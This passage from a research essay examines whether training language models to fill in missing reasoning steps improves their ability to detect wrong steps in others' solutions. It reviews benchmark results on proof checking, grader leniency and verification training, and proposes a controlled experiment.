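Leaving the later steps unchanged creates another shortcut. If 240 − 60 = 190 replaces the second step and the next line still reads 180 + 30 = 210, the detector can detect the error just from the mismatch between 190 and 180. A real author would probably have carried the 190 forward, and in the Sudoku experiments, later text that built on an error made the error look right. A model could create training examples of this kind by continuing the solution from the wrong step. The label would then mark the first error, as in ProcessBench.

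Clark and colleagues suggested an early form of this idea, "replaced span detection", in which a generator would write several tokens in a row and the discriminator would find them. They left it as a proposal. The chain-repair system of Cheng and colleagues already produces fillings that its verifier rejects, and these could be used to train a detector. Many of them left out a necessary step, so they could also train it to detect gaps.

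## Does practice in filling gaps carry over to judging other authors' steps?

A direct test would measure how many wrong steps a model finds in other authors' solutions before and after it is trained to restore masked or missing steps. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The studies of masked-thought fine-tuning, ClozeMath and MathFimer report how many problems the trained models solve, and the detection test for CoT-Bridge covered only deleted steps. The evidence on transfer is therefore indirect and comes from comparing the same models on both tasks and from experiments with other kinds of training.

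### Shared knowledge of what a step requires

The main argument for transfer is that filling gaps and checking steps draw on the same knowledge. If so, models that are good at one should tend to be good at the other. *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turned 6,885 how-to procedures from the website wikiHow into both kinds of exercise. In one, a step is missing at a marked position and the model picks it from four options. In the other, a step from a different procedure in the same category replaces one of the originals, and the model must identify the wrong step. Across 14 configurations of 12 models, the two scores correlate at about 0.93.

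Stronger models do better at almost everything, so a high correlation is weak evidence that one skill produces the other. Some models also did much better on one task than on the other. Qwen3 32B picked the missing step in 30.5% of cases, where guessing would give 25%, but found the wrong step in 57.3%. GPT-5.6-sol picked the missing step in 73.6% of cases and found the wrong step in 66.5%. The tasks are not equally hard, because one of the wrong options in the first task closely resembles the missing step, while the wrong step in the second comes from another procedure and may stand out by changing the subject. Even so, Qwen3 32B evidently did not need to be good at choosing missing steps to find many of the wrong ones.

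*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* provides a comparison closer to mathematics. Its benchmark, ProofGrid, tests 24 models on short proofs in formal logic. In one task, the model must find the first error in a proof or accept the proof as sound. In another, it restores masked formulas and rule names, and in a third, it fills gaps where whole parts of a proof are missing. The table gives the percentage of proofs each model handled correctly.

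| Model | Checking | Restoring masks | Filling gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94 | 98 | 92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92 | 90 | 93 |
| o3 | 82 | 75 | 77 |
| o4-mini | 79 | 49 | 45 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 60 | 13 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47 | 9 | 29 |
| Grok-3 | 34 | 19 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 17 | 30 |

The best models do all three tasks well, but weaker models rank differently from task to task. Grok-3 filled the gaps in 38% of proofs and Llama in only 7%, yet Llama was better at checking proofs. Much of this difference comes from how readily each model rejects a proof. Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 failed mostly by rejecting sound proofs (DeepSeek-V3 rejected 291 of the 300 it read), while Llama accepted 84% of all proofs. Practice in filling gaps could therefore teach a model more about valid steps without teaching it how readily to reject a proof.

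A model can also fail to use relevant knowledge it has. The same study found that models often wrote proofs containing faulty inferences that they rejected when shown those inferences alone.

Better evidence for shared knowledge comes from competition mathematics. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts mark 435 proofs by language models from 0 to 7, then compared automatic graders with the experts. Without a reference solution or marking scheme, OpenAI's o3 over-scored proofs by an average of 1.4 points on problems it could not solve. On problems it could solve, it did not over-score, and marked 0.9 points lower than it did with those materials. This suggests that a model judges a solution better if it can work out what the solution needs, which practice in filling gaps might help it do. However, the problems o3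 cannot solve probably also have more bad proofs, and a lenient grader can over-score a bad proof by more than a good one.

### Attention to the question

The other argument for transfer applies mainly to masked thought. Chen and colleagues suggest that hiding tokens in the solution may make a model less likely to misread the problem or write inconsistent steps. They found that the training made later numbers depend more on the question. This might help with checking, because a checker also has to keep going back to the question.

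Suppose a solution to the tank problem starts with 240 / 4 = 60 and continues with 240 + 60 = 300. The arithmetic is correct, and only the word "drains" in the question shows that the step is wrong. A model that relies more on the question should have a better chance of detecting this error. That reliance doesn't help with 240 − 60 = 190, which is wrong whatever the question says. If masked thought improves error detection, the gain should appear mostly on steps that misread the problem and hardly at all on arithmetic errors.

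Attention to the question can also help a model recover from an error without reporting it. In the altered-digit test, the model trained with masked thought continued with the right number but did not correct the false subtraction.

### What gap-filling never teaches

Ordinary gap-filling examples come from solutions that someone treated as correct, so every gap has a valid filling. The model never has to conclude that no sound step could connect the two sides. CoT-Bridge also trains on complete solutions, but these teach it to recognize when nothing is missing, not when a gap is impossible to fill.

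In ProofGrid's masking task, models were instructed to return an empty answer if no filling could work, although every proof in the set had a valid one. GPT-4o returned an empty answer for 222 of the 300 proofs. The researchers interpret such answers as a sign of uncertainty, which was especially common in some weaker models. A checker that treated GPT-4o's empty answers as warnings would raise false alarms on 74% of these sound proofs. Simply allowing a gap-filling model to refuse is therefore unlikely to make it a good checker. It would also need examples of gaps that cannot be filled, alongside hard ones that can.

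Training also teaches the model that the text around a gap is correct, so it learns to favour whatever fits that text. This can go wrong, as in the Sudoku experiments, where a model became more confident in a wrong digit as it wrote more text that agreed with that digit. As this argument would predict, practice with plausible wrong words prepared models better for spotting grammatical errors than practice with blanks did.

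Infilling can still provide a useful signal when something outside the solution is known to be correct. *Rethinking Reasoning with MDLMs* (2025) uses masked diffusion models to score partly finished reasoning, but its method requires the correct answer, which a checker usually doesn't have.

The most worrying argument against transfer is that gap-filling training rewards the model for explaining puzzling jumps. Explaining a jump is right if the author skipped something obvious, but it hides the error if the line after the jump is false.

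Ma and colleagues found similar leniency in their best grader, which combined five runs of o3, each with a reference solution and a marking scheme. They examined 50 proofs on which at least two of the runs had differed from the experts by two points or more. When a proof relied on a false general claim, the grader often treated the claim as merely unjustified and gave partial credit. For example, a proof by DeepSeek-R1 stated that a certain function is never negative. Simple counterexamples disprove this and invalidate the whole argument, but the grader treated the error as a missing justification.

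The study shows that even a strong grader given the correct solution can mistake a false step for an incomplete one. It doesn't link this leniency to gap-filling training, but training a model to complete whatever it reads could plausibly make the mistake more common.

The grader was also sometimes too harsh. It required justification for some trivial steps, and in one proof it rejected every angle relation that followed a mislabelled point. It gave too much credit, by more than one point, to 10.8% of proofs and too little to 12.2%. Making such a grader stricter would probably replace some of its lenient errors with harsh ones, so the improvement it needs is in telling whether a missing justification exists.

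### Training to solve and training to verify

Filling gaps is a way to practice producing correct steps, so it is useful to know whether other practice of this kind improves judgment. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind masked thought, used reinforcement learning to train two copies of the same model. One copy earned rewards for writing solutions with correct final answers, and the other for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. Both trained on the same problems, with the same batch size, for 1,000 training steps. The verification data contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so the model could not succeed by always giving the same verdict.

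The researchers then asked each model to judge solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Base model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 45.58 | 45.95 | 62.31 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 59.82 | 55.19 | 65.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 64.46 | 68.84 | 69.50 |

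For the two smaller models, training to solve did little for judgment or made it worse, while training to verify helped a good deal. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the largest tested, training to solve helped nearly as much as training to verify, adding 4.4 points compared with 5.0. The team describes the gains from solving as marginal overall, but this result leaves open whether training to solve becomes more useful for judgment as models grow.

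The gain at 7B may not depend on reading the steps. The models judged whole solutions, which counted as correct if their final answers matched the reference. A model can give the right verdict by solving the problem itself and comparing answers, which becomes easier as it gets better at solving problems. The results also do not separate missed errors from false alarms, so a model might have improved only by becoming stricter or more lenient.

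In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the openings of solutions to 1,545 problems and insert mistakes, then asked each model to continue. The verification-trained model reached the right answer much more often than the others, while the solving-trained model did only slightly better than the original. They interpret this as better detection and correction of errors, but they scored the final answer, so the test measures robustness to mistakes rather than the ability to detect them.

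Learning to verify did carry over to solving. On six mathematics benchmarks, the smallest verification-trained model averaged 21.7%, compared with 20.2% for the smallest solving-trained model. The averages were 29.5% and 28.5% for the middle size, and 38.4% and 38.9% for the largest. This gives developers who want a model that can do both some reason to start with verification.

Infilling might transfer to checking better than solving did, because it involves fitting a step between two others. That is the part of infilling that most resembles checking, and a solver, who writes from left to right, never has to do it. The experiments on solving mainly undermine the broader assumption that any practice in producing correct steps also improves judgment.

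### A game with helpful and misleading critics

One form of training did improve the detection of individual wrong steps without using step labels. In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model solve a problem and then respond to a critic. A helpful critic pointed out the mistake in a wrong solution without giving the correct one, while a misleading critic invented a mistake in a right solution. The solver did not know which critic it faced, and it won by correcting a wrong answer or keeping a right one.

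In the tank problem, a misleading critic might object that the quarter should be taken after the 30 litres are added. A solver that correctly answered 210 has to recognize that this objection contradicts the question. If the solver answered 220 instead, it has to accept a valid objection to its subtraction. Unlike gap-filling, the game regularly shows the model false claims and rewards it for rejecting them.

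The researchers trained each role on the rounds it won. They balanced the solver's training data with 10,000 examples each of correct first answers, successful resistance and successful correction. After two rounds of training, they tested whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could tell correct steps from incorrect ones, using 200 examples of each from the model's own solutions to problems it could usually solve. GPT-4o identified the first wrong step in each faulty solution.

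Accuracy rose from 64.4 to 69.3% on GSM8K and from 55.4 to 67.5% on MATH500. The researchers also compared the game with other training, for which they report only F1.

| Training | GSM8K, F1 | MATH500, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | 64.4 |
| Solving practice, keeping only correct answers | 75.4 | 67.4 |
| Preferring a better step to a worse one (Step-DPO) | 69.8 | 58.2 |
| Game with both critics | 76.9 | 71.4 |
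| Game with only the misleading critic | 76.2 | 69.7 |
| Game with only the helpful critic | 76.2 | 68.9 |

The rise in accuracy is more convincing than the rise in F1. If a test contains equal numbers of right and wrong steps, giving the same verdict every time can earn an F1 of 66.7 with an accuracy of only 50%. The original model's F1 on MATH500 was 64.4, which is below 66.7. However, the researchers do not report accuracy for the other methods.

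The Step-DPO result is the most relevant to transfer. Step-DPO trains a model to prefer one version of a step over another, so it gives more direct practice at writing good steps than final-answer training does. It improved the model's long reasoning on hard problems, from 25.3% to 27.6%, but lowered its F1 for detecting wrong steps on both datasets. Gap-filling could have the same effect, since it also trains the model to write better steps without requiring it to judge whether a step is correct.

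Playing against only one critic made the model worse at correcting itself on MATH. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned either to depend on the critic or to ignore it. A model trained to fill gaps could develop a similarly one-sided habit if every training example requires adding a step.

The game is still only partial evidence about judging other authors' work, because the steps came from the model's own solutions. The tester also pointed to the step in question, so the model did not have to search a whole solution for the error.

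### Training on verdicts about steps

*StepWiser* (2025) supports training on the judgment itself. It trained a judge to reason about each step before giving a verdict. The step labels came from continuing a solution many times from each point and counting how often it reached the right answer. On ProcessBench, judges trained on these labels did much better than models trained only on final answers.

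The quality of the labels also matters. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low ProcessBench F1 for a model trained on automatically guessed labels. The best model in that comparison was trained on a large additional set of step labels.

Even direct practice in finding wrong steps may not carry over well to new material. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a model that was trained to judge steps in artificial symbolic problems and then tested on the mathematical parts of ProcessBench. Its average F1 rose from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 training examples and to 19.2 with 20,000. The gain is encouraging, but 19.2 is still a poor score. A gap-filling model would have to learn a new task as well as apply it to a new subject, so there is little reason to expect a large improvement without some training in judging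 steps.

### How well strong models find wrong steps

Gap-filling training has less to add if models already find most errors. On a harder ProofGrid task, models checked 300 longer proofs in formal logic, including 53 that a program had altered to introduce an error. Always answering "sound" would give an accuracy of 82%, so sound and faulty proofs need separate scores. The last column gives approximate values calculated from each model's published accuracy on all the proofs and on the faulty ones.

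| Model | Wrong step found, % of faulty proofs | Passed as sound, % of sound proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 91 | 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88 | 98 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75 | 97 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 | 88 |

GPT-5.2 flagged 91% of the faulty proofs but located the error in only 64%. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged all of them. Locating errors was also harder in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, which tested Gemini 3.1 on 100 artificial solutions of seven to ten steps. The model scored 94.1% when judging every step but found the first unsupported step in only 82.5% of solutions.

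Results are worse for less formal material. In *StepBench*, the best model found the foreign step in 71.1% of the procedures. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of identifying the step responsible for the failure in 126 failed runs by AI agents. The best method was right 45.2% of the time, compared with 11.9% for choosing at random. Every example in both tests contains an error, so neither test measures false alarms.

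Newer models may well do better than these. But the results suggest that the strongest models can now find planted errors in formal proofs fairly easily, though not errors in messier records of what people or agents did. An experiment on transfer should include some of these messier records, or use a smaller model that still has room to improve.

### An experiment that would settle the question

The experiment would train several copies of one base model on the same problems, each in a different way. The tank problem shows what each copy would learn.

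| Training | What the model reads after the question | What it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | Nothing | The whole solution |
| Masking | The solution so far, with random tokens blank | The next token of the intact solution |
| Infilling | 240 / 4 = 60, [blank], 180 + 30 = 210 | 240 − 60 = 180 |
| Gap detection | 240 / 4 = 60, 180 + 30 = 210 | A step is missing after the first line: 240 − 60 = 180 |
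| Wrong-step detection | 240 / 4 = 60, 240 − 60 = 190, 190 + 30 = 220 | The second step is wrong |

Every copy should get the same amount of computation, which several of the earlier comparisons did not ensure. The researchers should also test the original model and repeat each kind of training a few times, since scores can vary by several points between runs.

The copy trained on wrong steps would have an unfair advantage because only it was trained to give this kind of verdict. An infilling model might detect an error and still answer badly because it has only learned to write missing steps. To reduce this problem, the researchers could briefly train every copy on the same labelled verdicts after its main training, and test it before and after this extra training. If infilling helped only after the extra training, it would have taught the model something useful that the model could not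 yet express as a verdict.

The test solutions should come from people and from models outside the base model's family, because models can be lenient towards familiar work. In Ma and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro over-scored its own proofs by an average of 1.42 points but scored o3's almost correctly on average. Human errors are needed too, because people misread questions and skip steps in ways that models may not. The training errors should come from a different source than the test errors.

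Studies should report results separately for arithmetic errors, misread questions, contradictions, unjustified claims and missing steps. If the arguments for transfer are right, masking should help most with misread questions, infilling with steps that contradict the lines around them, and gap detection with missing steps. If all the methods improved every category equally, a general gain in mathematical ability would be the more likely explanation.

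The test also needs many sound solutions, including some with unusual but correct steps, such as 240 × 3/4 = 180, and some that skip only steps that a reader can easily fill in. The fairest comparison would adjust each model to the same false-alarm rate, perhaps 5%, and then count the errors each one finds.

The test would have to be fairly large. If two models each find about 40% of the errors in separate sets of 1,000 faulty solutions, chance alone could produce a difference of four points between them. With 200 examples of one error type, the difference could be nearly ten points. Testing every model on the same solutions would reduce this noise somewhat.

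A further test would show whether gap-filling makes a model explain errors away. It would use pairs of solutions that make the same kind of jump, where only one jump is valid.

| Solution | Good response | Explaining the error away |
|---|---|---|
| 240 / 4 = 60, 180 + 30 = 210 | Supply 240 − 60 = 180, or accept the solution | Not applicable |
| 240 / 4 = 60, 190 + 30 = 220 | Object that nothing supports 190 | Supply a reason for 190, such as water left in the pipe |

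The researchers would ask each model to review the solution, without saying whether it contained an error or a gap. They would count how often the model flags the false line, corrects it without comment, leaves it unchanged or makes up a justification for it. They could then give the model's revised solution to a separate checker. If the checker missed the error more often than in the original solution, the gap-filling model would have made the work harder to supervise.

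Researchers could also train one more copy on a mixture of ordinary gaps and impossible ones, where the correct output for an impossible gap is an objection. If ordinary infilling leads models to explain errors away and this mixture does not, the cause is probably the lack of impossible gaps in training, which would be fairly easy to fix.

A rough first version of this test would need no new training. MathFimer and CoT-Bridge both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so anyone with all three models could run them on ProcessBench and on these pairs. The two gap-fillers were trained on different solutions, so a difference between them would be hard to explain. But if neither found more errors than Qwen2.5-Math-7B at the same rate of false alarms, that would be the first direct evidence against transfer.
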